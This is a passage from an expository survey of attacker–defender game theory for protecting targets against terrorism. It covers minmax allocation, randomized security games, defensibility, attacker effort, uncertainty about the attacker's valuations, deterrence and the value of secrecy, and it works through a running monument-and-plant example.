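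The margin should be larger still if the attacker often errs. Under the logit rule used earlier, the exact minmax allocation gives an expected loss of 46.5, compared with only 41 with no protection at all. The best division of 0.8 units is about 0.38 for the monument and 0.42 for the plant, which brings the expected loss to 27. More than half the budget now goes to the target that the attacker likes less, and the best division again depends on the defender's losses. Powell's rule is therefore best suited to an attacker who reliably picks the better option, and is a poor guide to the exact division when the attacker does not.

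### Guards that cannot be in two places

Many kinds of protection cannot be divided between targets. Suppose the defender has one guard, who stops any attack at their post. If the guard always stands at the monument, the attacker sees this and destroys the plant, and the defender loses 100. If the guard always stands at the plant, the attacker destroys the monument, and the defender loses 40. A visible guard with a fixed post therefore cannot reduce the loss below the 40 suffered with no guard.

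The defender does better by moving the guard at random. If the guard is at the monument with probability *c* and at the plant otherwise, the attacker expects to gain 10 × (1 − *c*) from attacking the monument and 6 × *c* from attacking the plant. These are equal when *c* is 0.625. If the defender makes *c* very slightly smaller, the attacker will choose the monument. The attack then succeeds with probability of about 0.375, and the defender's expected loss is about 15. The calculation is the same as for a divisible budget of 1, with the probability that the guard is present replacing spending.

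The attacker may know the probabilities but must not know where the guard is on the day. An attacker who could see that would strike the plant whenever the guard was at the monument and the monument whenever the guard was at the plant. The expected loss would be 0.625 × 100 + 0.375 × 40 = 77.5, almost twice the loss from leaving the guard permanently at the plant. Kiekintveld and colleagues call a fixed policy a liability for the defender and a credible random one an advantage. To be credible, the attacker must believe that the defender will keep to the random policy even when tempted to depart from it. Once the defender expects an attack on the monument, it may want to keep the guard there every day, but an attacker who notices will switch to the plant.

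These games are called security games. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to know only how often each target is guarded, not what the defender would lose, but the defender must know the attacker's values to work out the right probabilities. In their example, the defender has one guard for three targets that the attacker likes equally, and gains a different amount from catching the attacker at each. To minimize the attacker's best payoff, the defender guards each target a third of the time. A defender who instead maximized its own worst outcome would guard them with probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and the attacker would choose the least guarded target.

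Security games generally allow a failed attack to affect both sides' payoffs. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, an attack on an unguarded target gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20, while an attack on a guarded one gives the attacker −10 and the defender 5. Minimizing the attacker's best payoff is still the right approach as long as guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, and the defender can cover each target independently.

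Kiekintveld and colleagues used this result to build a fast method called ORIGAMI. It starts with the target worth most to the attacker when unguarded, and covers it until it is only as attractive as the next one. It then covers both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match a third, and so on. It stops when the defender runs out of guards or when some target is guarded all the time and still yields the attacker as much as the others. With 0.8 units for the monument and the plant, the method first puts 0.4 on the monument, which lowers its value to the attacker to 6, the same as the plant's. It then splits the remaining 0.4, adding 0.15 to the monument and 0.25 to the plant.

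The speed matters because older methods listed every placement of the guards. Los Angeles International Airport had about 800 placements for its dog teams, which a computer could handle, but ten guards and 100 targets give about 17 trillion. Since the payoffs depend only on the chance that the attacked target has a guard, Kiekintveld and colleagues could replace the list with one probability per target.

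Real schedules can make the required probabilities impossible. The US Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on flights, and an officer who flies out has to fly back. If an officer can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, no schedule covers flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2. Powell's rule may not hold then, because covering one target forces the defender to cover another, perhaps more heavily than the rule requires. Kiekintveld and colleagues therefore use a slower program for the air marshals, which searches directly for the defender's best payoff.

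Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) give explicit formulas for some of these games in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*. They consider drones attacking a group of tanks, and derive each tank's share of protection from the other tanks' shares and the attacker's gains and costs. As in Powell's theorem, the equations that make the tanks equally attractive to the attacker do not include the defender's payoffs, which help to choose among the solutions when there is more than one.

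Their example with eight tanks also shows what can happen when protection does not hurt the attacker. Hitting the eighth tank is worth 4 to the attacker if it is unprotected and 5 if it is protected. One solution leaves that tank unprotected and holds the attacker to 4 whichever tank it hits, while another puts all the protection on the eighth tank and gives the attacker 5 for any tank. The defender sometimes prefers the second, so minimizing the attacker's payoff is no longer always best. The choice depends on how likely the attacker is to hit each tank. Iqbal and colleagues assume the defender can observe this, which is hard to reconcile with a game in which the attacker chooses last.

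### How much a defence can save

A government that knows the best defence must still decide whether it is worth buying. Bier and Gutfraind propose an index for this called defensibility. It is the value that survives an attack with the defence in place, minus the value that survives without it, divided by the total value of the system. Because the index is a fraction, a government could use it to compare systems as different as a power grid and a water network.

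In Bier and Gutfraind's example of property losses in ten American urban areas, protecting New York saves $298 million out of a total of $719 million, so the defensibility with one protected city is 41 per cent. Averaged over defences that protect from one to ten cities, it is 53 per cent. The average is 11 per cent for airport departures, where no single airport dominates, and only about 2.5 per cent for an invented system of ten assets with mostly similar values. Protecting a few targets saves very little if there is always another almost as good. In that case, Bier and Gutfraind suggest looking at retaliation, intelligence or emergency response instead.

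These figures assume that the attacker shares the defender's values. In the earlier example, where the attacker chooses airports by city population and the defender does not realize this, the average for airports drops from 11 to about 5 per cent. The defender there uses what Bier and Gutfraind call a "reflexive" strategy, protecting the assets it values most. A "predictive" strategy protects the assets the attacker is most likely to choose. The next table compares the two strategies on the same data, again assuming perfect protection.

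| Airports protected | Departures lost per year, reflexive strategy | Departures lost per year, best strategy for a defender who knows the attacker's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 248,000 | 248,000 |
| 1 | 248,000 | 166,000 |
| 2 | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| 3 | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| 4 | 166,000 | 140,000 |
| 7 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

With one airport to protect, an informed defender chooses Los Angeles and leaves La Guardia in New York open to attack. A second or third unit of protection does not help, because protecting La Guardia as well would send the attacker to O'Hare, and protecting O'Hare too would send the attacker to Philadelphia, which has slightly more departures than La Guardia. With four units, the defender should protect all four airports, because the attack then moves to Washington's National Airport, the least busy of the ten. When protection is all or nothing, the defender protects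 targets in the attacker's order of preference and stops just before the one whose loss would do the least damage.

Bier and Gutfraind give a smaller case in which the reflexive strategy fails. Three assets are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender and 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker, and the defender can protect only one. If the defender protects the asset it values at 10, it loses the one it values at 5, but if it protects the one it values at 5, it loses only the one it values at 1.

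Knowing the attacker's ranking raises the average defensibility of the airports only from about 5 to about 6 per cent. One reason is that an attacker with different values does less damage even without any defence. Bier and Gutfraind prove that when both sides choose as well as they can, the defender is no worse off against such an attacker than against one who shares its values. In the running example, an attacker who shares the defender's values would hit the unprotected plant, causing a loss of 100, and the best use of 0.8 units would cut that loss to 34. Against the attacker who prefers the monument, the same budget cuts the loss from 40 to 18, so the defence saves less even though the final loss is smaller.

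The index can also fall below zero, although Bier and Gutfraind describe it as lying between 0 and 1. If the defender protects only Los Angeles and La Guardia, which sends the attack to O'Hare, the defensibility is about −7 per cent. Spending all 0.8 units on the monument gives −43 per cent. The lower bound of zero holds only if the defender avoids harmful deflection, so an analyst who assumes this bound could miss the defences that make matters worse.

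Random placement also improves on fixed protection here. If one mobile guard spends 37 per cent of its time at Los Angeles, 35 per cent at La Guardia and 28 per cent at O'Hare, the three airports are about equally attractive to an attacker who cares about population. A defender who leaves La Guardia slightly more attractive than the others expects to lose about 107,000 departures, compared with 166,000 under a perfect defence fixed at one airport.

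### When the attacker chooses how hard to attack

In the models so far, the attacker picks one target, and the amount of protection there determines the attack's chance of success. A real attacker can also respond to protection by putting in more people, time or money. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose a level of effort at each target, and find that protection can either discourage the attacker or lead it to put in more effort.

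In one of their examples with a single target, the chance of success is

effort / (10 × (effort + protection + 1)),

and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. An attacker who values the target at 25 puts in less effort as protection grows, and gives up once protection reaches 1.5. An attacker who values it at 500 behaves differently. With no protection, that attacker's best effort is about 6.1 and the attack succeeds 8.6 per cent of the time. As protection rises to 11.5, the best effort doubles to 12.5. Only beyond that point does effort begin to fall, reaching zero when protection is 49.

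The attacker's extra effort offsets only part of the benefit of protection. At a protection level of 11.5, the chance of success is 5 per cent, below 8.6 per cent. But a defender who expected effort to stay at 6.1 would have predicted 3.3 per cent and overestimated the benefit.

With several targets, whether protecting one deflects the attack to another depends on the cost of effort. Zhuang and Bier show that if every unit of effort costs the same, the attacker has no budget limit, and neither side is especially drawn to or averse to large risks, each target can be treated as a separate game. The attacker puts effort into a target whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, regardless of the others. Protecting the monument would then reduce the threat there without increasing it at the plant.

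Deflection returns when the attacker's total effort is limited, or when each further unit of effort costs more than the last. Zhuang and Bier give an example with rising costs in which the attacker values one target at 100 and a second at 3,000, and both sides choose at the same time. In equilibrium, the attacker ignores the first target and the defender protects it only against natural disasters. If the first target stood alone, the attacker would attack it and the defender would protect it against terrorism. The second target draws the attacker's effort away from the first, just as the monument keeps the attacker away from the plant.

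The change becomes gradual in a version of the running example where the attacker can divide one unit of effort between the monument and the plant, and can succeed at both. The chance of success at each is effort / (effort + protection). Protection at the plant stays at 1 while the defender adds protection at the monument, and the attacker redivides the effort each time to maximise the total payoff.

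| Protection at the monument | Share of effort at the monument | Success probability at the monument | Success probability at the plant | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.13 | 0.35 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 32% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 43.3 |
| 7 | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 50.0 |

The loss now changes gradually rather than jumping. It falls a little, levels off and then rises as the attacker shifts effort from the monument to the plant. This may be more awkward for the defender, because no sudden increase in the loss shows that additional protection has started to do harm.

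The best division also changes. If the defender has three units, putting two on the monument and one on the plant gives the expected loss of 38.4 in the table. Reversing the amounts lowers the loss to 23.4, which is close to the best the defender can do. The plant should now get more protection, even though the attacker prefers the monument. Powell's rule gives no weight to the loss at the plant because no attack takes place there, but when the attacker spreads effort over both targets, the defender has to count the losses at both.

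*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) covers the general case, in which both sides divide limited budgets among many targets. The defender does best when a little more protection at any defended target would reduce the total loss by the same amount. That reduction includes the direct effect on the attack's chance of success and the indirect effect of the attacker shifting effort among targets. In the study's data on American infrastructure and urban areas, the defender spends more on targets that the attacker values highly, and the attacker spends less on targets that the defender values highly, because those are harder to attack successfully.

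The study also tests the assumption, shared by most of the models discussed so far, that the attacker attacks only one target. If the attacker can spread resources over several targets, a defender who plans for an attack on one suffers higher expected losses than a defender who plans for attacks on several. The assumption becomes less safe as the attacker's budget grows, because a richer attacker concentrates less on the most valuable target and attacks more of the others.

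An attacker's taste for risk can have a similar effect. Zhuang and Bier prove that an attacker who is drawn to the chance of a very large total loss may attack two targets together even if neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest this may help explain the four simultaneous hijackings of September 2001 and the ten train bombings in Madrid in 2004. The explanation is speculative, since attackers might also strike several places at once because they can surprise the defender only the first time. If it is right, a defender who checks each target separately could conclude that none needs protection and still face an attack on several.

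## The best defence when the attacker's valuations are uncertain

Powell's rule requires the defender to know what every target is worth to the attacker, but most defenders have only a rough idea. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson therefore give the defender a probability distribution over the attacker's values instead of the values themselves. In Bier's account of the model, the basic game is otherwise unchanged, and the attacker still knows its own values and sees the protection.

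The defender cannot work out in advance which target the attacker will choose, only how likely each choice is. Let *h*ᵢ be the probability, under the defender's distribution, that *a*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ is larger than the same product at every other target. The expected loss is then

*L* = *d*₁ × *p*₁ × *h*₁ + *d*₂ × *p*₂ × *h*₂ + …

Each *h* depends on every *p*, because protecting one target makes the attacker more likely to choose another. With two targets and no outside option, *h*₁ depends only on the ratio of *p*₁ to *p*₂. The defender minimises either *L* with a fixed budget or the sum of *L* and the cost of protection.

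The distribution can put most of its weight on values close to the defender's own losses, as long as it puts some on other values. The defender cannot work out *h* from each target's average value to the attacker alone. Suppose the monument is worth 100 to one attacker in ten and nothing to the rest, while the plant is worth 6 to all of them. The monument's average value is 10, as in the running example, but nine attackers in ten choose the plant. Learning more about a target's value can therefore lead the defender to protect it either more or less.

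### Why neither side needs to randomize

The attacker picks the target that is better for it. When the attacker's valuations vary continuously, an exact tie has zero probability, so the defender no longer relies on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour.

The defender has no reason to randomize either. If the attacker sees the chosen division, randomizing among several divisions gives an average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. If the attacker sees only the odds, randomizing still doesn't help, because protective spending has diminishing returns. Suppose the defender spends 0 or 2 units at a site, each half the time. Spending 1 unit every time would make an attack there no more likely to succeed on average, because the first unit reduces the risk more than the second. A fixed division can therefore protect every site at least as well as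 the random one for no more money.

This argument fails when protection can't be divided, as with the single guard who had to move between the monument and the plant. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether a computer can efficiently find an equilibrium when guards can't be divided and the attacker may be one of several types, but does not answer the question.

### When a target is too secure

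With two targets, *h*₂ is 1 − *h*₁. A small change in *p*₁ then changes the expected loss at the rate

∂*L*/∂*p*₁ = *d*₁ × *h*₁ − (*d*₂ × *p*₂ − *d*₁ × *p*₁) × ∂*h*₁/∂*p*₁.

The first term is the direct benefit of protecting target 1, where attacks fail more often as *p*₁ falls. The second is the effect of attacks moving to target 2, which hurts the defender if an attack there has a higher expected loss than one on target 1. Target 1 is "too secure", in Bier's phrase, when the second term outweighs the first.

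The condition is easier to read in percentages. Let *e* be the percentage by which *h*₁ falls when *p*₁ falls by 1 per cent. Target 1 is too secure when

(*d*₂ × *p*₂) / (*d*₁ × *p*₁) > 1 + 1/*e*.

If attacks hardly respond to protection, *e* is close to zero, so the right side is very large and more protection is safe. If the defender knows the attacker's values exactly, *e* is infinite at the point where the attacker switches, and the condition reduces to the earlier comparison of *d*/*a* at the two targets. With more than two targets, *d*₂ × *p*₂ becomes the average expected loss at the targets the attacks move to.

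When the condition holds, the defender would refuse extra protection at target 1 even if it were free. Bier finds that any target, however valuable, can be overprotected relative to the others. This is because the left side of the formula grows without limit as *p*₁ approaches zero, while the right side usually stays finite. A defender would therefore not want to make one target perfectly safe unless it could do the same for the other. However, if the distribution rules out extreme values, no attacker chooses target 1 once *p*₁ is low enough, and further protection makes no difference.

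### The monument and the plant

Suppose the defender of the monument and the plant thinks that the attacker chooses the monument with probability

*h*₁ = 10*p*₁ / (10*p*₁ + 6*p*₂).

This is the exact result if the attacker's two values are independent draws from exponential distributions with averages of 10 and 6. Those distributions are very wide, and either value could easily be less than half its average or more than double it. With the plant unprotected, *p*₂ is 1 and the expected loss is

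*L* = (400*p*₁² + 600) / (10*p*₁ + 6).

A better-informed defender can raise both terms in *h*₁ to the fourth power, making it (10*p*₁)⁴ / ((10*p*₁)⁴ + (6*p*₂)⁴). The attacker's valuations then have a standard deviation of about 28 per cent of their average, instead of 100 per cent.

| *p*₁ | Expected loss, poorly informed defender | Expected loss, better-informed defender | Expected loss, attacker's values known |
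|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 62.5 | 46.9 | 40 |
| 0.93 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| 0.76 | 61.1 | 49.9 | 30.4 |
| 0.50 | 63.6 | 74.0 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 77.0 | 98.9 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The poorly informed defender does best at a *p*₁ of about 0.76, but gains only 1.4 compared with leaving the monument unprotected. If *p*₁ falls below 0.56, this defender would do better with no protection. The better-informed defender should stop lowering *p*₁ even sooner, at about 0.93, and gains only 0.4.

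As the defender's information improves, the best *p*₁ rises from 0.76 to about 0.95 when both terms are cubed, then falls to 0.81 at the tenth power and 0.73 at the twentieth. It approaches 0.6, the switching point when the attacker's values are known. A defender with moderately good information expects most attacks to hit the monument, where they do less harm, and even slight protection there drives some of them to the plant. With very good information, the defender knows that the attacker will stay at the monument until *p*₁ is close to 0.6, and can safely protect it until then. The lowest achievable loss falls throughout, from 61.1 to 46.5 at the fourth power, 35.6 at the tenth and 24 with full knowledge.

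If the poorly informed defender instead protects the plant and leaves the monument unprotected, the expected loss falls from 62.5 to 37.9 as *p*₂ drops to about 0.19. It then rises to 40 as the plant becomes perfectly safe, because every attack then targets the unprotected monument. Overprotecting the plant therefore also increases the expected loss, but by far less than overprotecting the monument does.

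### Dividing a budget under uncertainty

When the defender knew the attacker's valuations, the first 0.4 units of the budget all went to the monument. The poorly informed defender should instead spend the first 0.48 units on the plant and only then start protecting the monument. As before, the budget in the next table is 0.8 units, and each unit lowers the success probability by 1. The table shows how that budget is divided, and its two columns on the right give the losses from the two fixed rules compared earlier, Powell's minmax allocation and the division that makes the defender's own expected loss equal at both targets.

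| Defender's information | Best division (monument, plant) | Expected loss, best division | Expected loss, minmax | Expected loss, equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.21, 0.59 | 33.8 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Better | 0.37, 0.43 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Complete | 0.55, 0.25 | 18 | 18 | 34.3 |

The minmax allocation makes the two targets equally attractive on average, so under uncertainty the attacker chooses each half the time. The poorly informed defender does almost as well by ignoring the attacker's preferences. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, describes this as a general pattern in models of uncertain attackers. A defender who knows less about the attacker's aims should base the allocation more on its own losses.

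The defender's losses now affect the division directly. If the loss at the plant doubled to 200, the poorly informed defender would move most of the monument's protection to the plant, spending 0.05 on the monument and 0.75 on the plant. Under Powell's rule, the division would not change.

Bier finds that a defender with a fixed budget does best by spending all of it. The defender can spend any spare money on both targets, lowering the attacker's chance of success at each by the same percentage, which shifts no attacks. This is consistent with sometimes refusing free protection, which is harmful only when the defender has to put it where it would shift attacks to a more damaging target.

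That argument does not apply when the defender gains from catching attackers at particular places, as in *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (2020), a study of patrols against poachers.

In one paper's model, a defender with enough patrols to cover every target sometimes does better by leaving some patrols unused, because a weakly guarded target lures the attacker. The paper explains that patrollers can raise their expected payoff this way, and that some real patrollers deliberately ignore tips.

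### Targets best left undefended

Even when the defender spends the whole budget, the best division may leave a target unprotected. If the defender's loss at the monument were below about 15 instead of 40, the poorly informed defender would spend all 0.8 units on the plant. Moving a little protection to the monument would make some attacks on it fail, but it would also reduce the plant's protection and draw more attacks to the plant. Bier finds that undefended targets are most likely when the budget is small and the defender's losses differ widely between targets.

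*Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) reaches a similar result when the defender also doesn't know how strong the attacker is. In this model, an attack's chance of success depends on both the attacker's effort and the protection, and the defender pays for every unit of protection. Hausken proves that, whatever one asset is worth, the defender leaves the second unprotected if its value is low enough. In one example, a defender who values both assets at 10 spends 1.08 on each. If one of them is worth only 0.5, the defender spends nothing on it and 1.00 on the other.

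The best defence depends on how the defender treats uncertainty. Hausken reports that Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012) gave the defender only upper and lower limits for the attacker's values, without probabilities, and looked for a defence that works across the whole range. Their defender protects every target. A defender who plans for unfavourable values within those limits has less reason to leave a target unprotected because an attack there is unlikely.

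### When a defender prefers less protection

Hausken also asks when a defender prefers less protection, and contrasts the answer with the 2007 model. The comparison uses curves joining the combinations of protection at two assets that leave the defender equally well off. If a curve slopes upward, a defender who adds protection at one asset has to add some at the other to stay equally well off. Hausken interprets this to mean that protecting one asset alone hurts the defender, and finds that the slope can turn downward if an asset has a low value or is expensive to protect.

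The contrast is weaker than it looks. Hausken's curves include the cost of protection, while the corresponding curves in the 2007 model leave it out. With costs included, the slope is upward when more spending helps the defender at one asset and hurts at the other, and downward when it helps at both or hurts at both. In Hausken's example with the cheap asset, the slope is downward where the defender has already overspent on the valuable asset and further spending on either is a loss, so it isn't evidence that the cheap asset needs more protection. Hausken also measures the slope at an asset with no protection, whereas "too secure" describes an asset that already has a lot.

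Hausken finds that a stronger attacker can lead the defender to spend either more or less. Suppose both assets are worth 10 to the defender, and the attacker's resources could be anything from zero to some maximum. As that maximum rises to 2.34, the defender spends more on each asset. Above 2.34, the defender spends less because competing with the attacker becomes too expensive. If small differences in effort nearly decide the outcome, the defender stops protecting both assets once the maximum exceeds 5.35, even though each is still worth 10.

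### Where the attack is likelier to fall

*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) finds that when a defender protects two sites without knowing the attacker's values, the attacker is more likely to strike the site where the defender's expected loss is lower. This is also true of the monument and the plant. When the poorly informed defender divides its protection as well as it can, the attacker strikes the monument 76 per cent of the time. The defender's expected loss from an attack is 31.5 at the monument and 41.2 at the plant.

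In Azim and Abdallah's two-site game, the defender knows that the attacker wants to cause the largest loss, so the defender tries to make the expected losses at the two sites equal. A defender who is uncertain about the attacker's valuations can do better by leaving the losses unequal and making the less damaging attack more attractive.

When each unit of protection lowers an attack's probability of success by a fixed percentage, the 2024 result follows from a short argument. Suppose the target more likely to be attacked also had the higher expected loss. Moving protection to it from the other target would stop more attacks at the likelier target and shift some of the remaining attacks to the one with the lower expected loss. Both effects help the defender, so the original division of protection could not have been the best one.

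The pattern can fail if each unit of defence instead lowers an attack's success probability by a fixed amount, as in the running example. Suppose the attacker's average values were reversed, with the monument worth 6 and the plant 10. The poorly informed defender should then spend about 0.09 on the monument and 0.71 on the plant. The attacker chooses the monument 66 per cent of the time, and an attack there causes an expected loss of 36.5, compared with 28.7 at the plant. The likelier attack is also the more damaging one, but the defender should not shift protection to the monument. Moving a hundredth of a unit there from the plant would lower the success probability of an attack on the monument by about 1 per cent of its current level, but raise that of an attack on the plant by more than 3 per cent.

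### Many targets

Uncertainty matters more as the number of targets grows. Bier first considers *N* targets that look identical to the defender, who values them equally, pays the same to protect each one and has the same beliefs about what each is worth to the attacker. The attacker may still strongly prefer one, but the defender cannot tell which, so each has a 1/*N* chance of attack. If the defender has to pay for protection and *N* is large enough, the best policy is to protect none of them.

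Suppose a successful attack on any of *N* targets causes a loss of 100, and spending 1 unit on a target lowers the chance of success there from 1 to 0.9. Protecting every target reduces the expected loss by 10 but costs *N*, so it is not worthwhile with more than ten targets. Protecting only one reduces the expected loss by at most 10/*N*, because the attacker would probably have chosen another target. Separate owners might still pay for protection to push the attack onto one another, but a single defender of all the targets gains nothing from that.

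Bier then adds one target that stands out. If the attacker is more likely to strike it than any other, the defender of a very large number of targets should protect at most that one. Bier's example is a country with one large water system in the capital and many small ones in towns. Even if the attacker is equally drawn to the large system and the small ones as a group, any particular small system is very unlikely to be attacked. If the attacker is no more likely to strike the capital's system than any other, the defender may do best to protect nothing, however much it values that system. If 1,000 targets are equally likely to be struck, the expected loss from one worth 10,000 to the defender is only 10.

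According to Bier, the defender may want to protect the standout target even if the defender values it less than the others. The running example suggests a limit to this. Suppose there are several identical, unprotected plants, each adding 6 to the denominator of *h*₁. With up to three plants, slight protection at the monument still lowers the expected loss. With four, any protection there raises the expected loss, from 82.4 when *p*₁ is 1 to 82.5 when it is 0.9, because too many of the attacks diverted from the monument hit a plant. As the number of plants grows, protecting the monument helps only if the defender's loss there is more than half the loss at a plant. If the attacker's values are instead independent draws from exponential distributions, protecting the monument is harmful with as few as three plants.

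Bier concludes that guarding every bridge or inspecting every shipping container is probably futile, and recommends concentrating on a few attractive targets or making attacks costlier to mount. Bier also suggests that governments might change how the public sees some attacks. If people saw certain attacks as unavoidable or less than catastrophic, the defender could focus on the most serious risks.

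### How much depends on the assumed distribution

The shape of the distribution changes the best level of protection, but often not the general pattern. Suppose the monument's value to the attacker is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 and the plant's anywhere from 0 to 12, so the averages are still 10 and 6. If only the monument is protected, the best *p*₁ is now about 0.87, which reduces the expected loss from 58 with no protection to 57.3. As with the exponential distributions, the gain is small, and protecting the monument heavily increases the expected loss.

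Added protection can never raise the expected loss if the attacker's values are exactly proportional to the defender's losses, but it can if they are proportional only on average. With average attacker values of 40 for the monument and 100 for the plant, and the same formula for *h*₁, making the monument perfectly safe raises the expected loss from 82.9 to 100, because attackers who would have preferred the monument now choose the plant. The harm shrinks as the defender becomes more certain that the attacker shares its values. With both terms in the formula raised to the fourth power, the expected loss rises only from 98.5 to 100.

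Published models disagree about how much uncertainty matters. Wang compares two from 2008, both of which describe the attacker's values with a skewed distribution. Bier and colleagues used a Rayleigh distribution and found that the degree of uncertainty had little effect on the best division, while Jenelius and colleagues used a Gumbel distribution and found a significant effect. In Bier and colleagues' model, switching to a different measure of what makes a target attractive changed the division considerably. A defender who models uncertainty only as random variation around one measure, such as property loss, may therefore miss the more serious possibility that the attacker cares about something else.

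Wang allows for this by adding an "unobserved attribute", a feature of the targets that matters to the attacker but that the defender hasn't identified. In one example, target 1 has the highest possible score on the only feature the defender knows about, and target 2 has the lowest. The defender doesn't know how the targets score on the hidden feature or how much weight the attacker gives it. It can still be best to spend more than half the budget on target 2 if the defender values it highly enough. Under Wang's assumptions, every target, even one that looks unattractive, keeps some chance of being attacked after any finite amount of protection.

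A second example from Wang examines how the defender's expected loss changes as the defender becomes surer that the attacker prefers target 1, assuming the defender always divides the budget as well as possible. If target 1 is worth no more to the defender than target 2, greater certainty never raises the expected loss, because the defender can concentrate protection on the likelier target, where an attack does no more damage than on the other. If target 1 is worth more to the defender, greater certainty also means that the more damaging attack is likelier. The expected loss may then fall, rise, or do both as certainty grows, and it rises when target 1 is worth much more than target 2. It rises because the attacker is more dangerous. Extra information about the same attacker could not raise the loss, since the defender could always ignore it.

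## Deterrence, secrecy and what the attacker can see

Most of the calculations so far set the outside option *K* to zero, which rules out deterrence. With a higher *K*, protection may lead the attacker to give up instead of switching targets.

With a *K* of 7, as shown earlier, the chemical plant is never worth attacking, and lowering *p*₁ at the monument to 0.7 is enough to keep the attacker away. If each unit of protection again lowers the success probability by 1, this takes 0.3 units.

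The same policy fails if *K* is 5. At a *p*₁ of 0.7, an attack on the monument is still worth 7, so the attacker goes ahead. More protection at the monument would only send the attack to the plant, as it did when *K* was zero. To deter the attack altogether, the defender has to reduce *p*₁ to at most 0.5 and *p*₂ to at most 0.83, so that neither target is worth more than 5. This takes about 0.67 units in total.

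If the protection takes time to build, the defender should start with the plant. The attack then stays at the monument, where the expected loss falls from 40 to 20 and then to zero as *p*₁ reaches 0.5. A defender who starts with the monument ends up with the same protection but faces an expected loss of 83 to 100 from the time *p*₁ drops below 0.6 until the plant's protection is complete.

In general, a defender has enough budget to deter the attack if the attacker's best payoff under the minmax allocation is no more than *K*. If that allocation does not deter the attacker, no other division of the same budget will. With 0.8 units, the attacker's best payoff is 4.5, so the defender can deter any attacker whose *K* is at least 4.5. The defender's losses affect whether deterrence is worthwhile, but not whether the budget can achieve it.

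### Changing the outside option

Bier notes that the defender can also raise *K*, for example through threats of retaliation, aid or better intelligence. Unlike a barrier, a higher *K* applies to every target at once. If there were ten plants instead of one, deterring an attacker with a *K* of 5 would take about 2.17 units of protection. Raising *K* to 6 would reduce that to 0.4, all of it at the monument. No plant would then be worth attacking, so protecting the monument would no longer risk deflecting the attack to one.

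The model represents all these influences as a single number, but Bier doubts that they are comparable. An attacker who gives up because another country is a better target still attacks that country.

Bier finds that the best amount of protection can first rise and then fall as *K* increases, when protection costs money. The running example shows why. Suppose, as before, that each tenth of a unit costs the defender 2, on the same scale as the losses.

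| *K* | Best amount of protection | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 29.3 | 0 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *K* is very low, deterrence costs more than it saves, so the defender spends a little on protecting the monument and accepts the attack. Once *K* passes 1.5, deterrence becomes cheaper and spending jumps to 1.6 units. As *K* rises further, less protection is needed to deter the attack. In Bier's model, the defender is unsure of the attacker's values, so protection changes the probability of an attack rather than preventing it at a known threshold.

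Both of Bier's examples come from the falling side. After the attacks of September 2001 suggested that al-Qaeda had less to lose than Americans had believed, spending on defence rose. Countries also spend little on defence against their allies, who would lose a great deal by attacking. The rising side is less comfortable for a government because it implies that some attackers have so little to lose that protecting targets to deter them wastes money.

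### Why a defender might publish its defences

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson find that the defender in their model prefers a public allocation of defences to a secret one. They treat secrecy as a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The attacker can't see the allocation but knows enough about the defender to work out what it is likely to be. A defender who goes public can announce the same allocation it would have chosen in secret. This does no harm, because the attacker would have anticipated that allocation anyway, and the defender may be able to announce a better one.

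In the running example, with 0.8 units and a *K* of zero, the best public division is 0.55 for the monument and 0.25 for the plant, and the expected loss is 18. If the division is secret, the defender chooses the same one, but the attacker strikes the plant two times in seven, and the expected loss rises to 34. The attacker cannot always strike the monument in the secret game, because the defender would then move protection there from the plant, making the plant the better target. A defender who has publicly committed to a division cannot make that change.

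Secrecy also makes deterrence harder when protection costs money. If hidden protection kept the attacker away, the defender could leave it out and save the money without anyone noticing. An attacker who understands this has no reason to believe that the protection exists.

The argument reverses for a defender who has protected the wrong targets. Suppose all 0.8 units are at the monument. If the attacker knows this, it strikes the plant and the defender loses 100; if it doesn't, it strikes the monument and the expected loss is 8. Bier accepts that such a defender might well prefer to keep its allocation secret.

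The secret defence has an expected loss of 8 if the attacker remains unaware of it, compared with 18 for the best public division, so a defender might choose it deliberately and not only to cover up a mistake. It is better than the public division only if the attacker has less than an 11 per cent chance of finding out or guessing correctly. The defender might manage that at a short-lived event, where the attacker has little time to study the security plans. It is less plausible for concrete barriers that have stood outside a monument for years.

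### When the defender has misjudged the attacker

In a later study, *On the value of exposure and secrecy of defense system*, Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) find that a government gains much from revealing its defences only when it and the terrorist value the targets fairly similarly, and that the advantage disappears when their valuations are far apart. A government that reveals its defences may spend too much on the targets it believes the terrorist values highly, and the terrorist may then attack others it left undefended. Under secrecy the government protects every target, which makes its defence less sensitive to mistakes about what the terrorist values.

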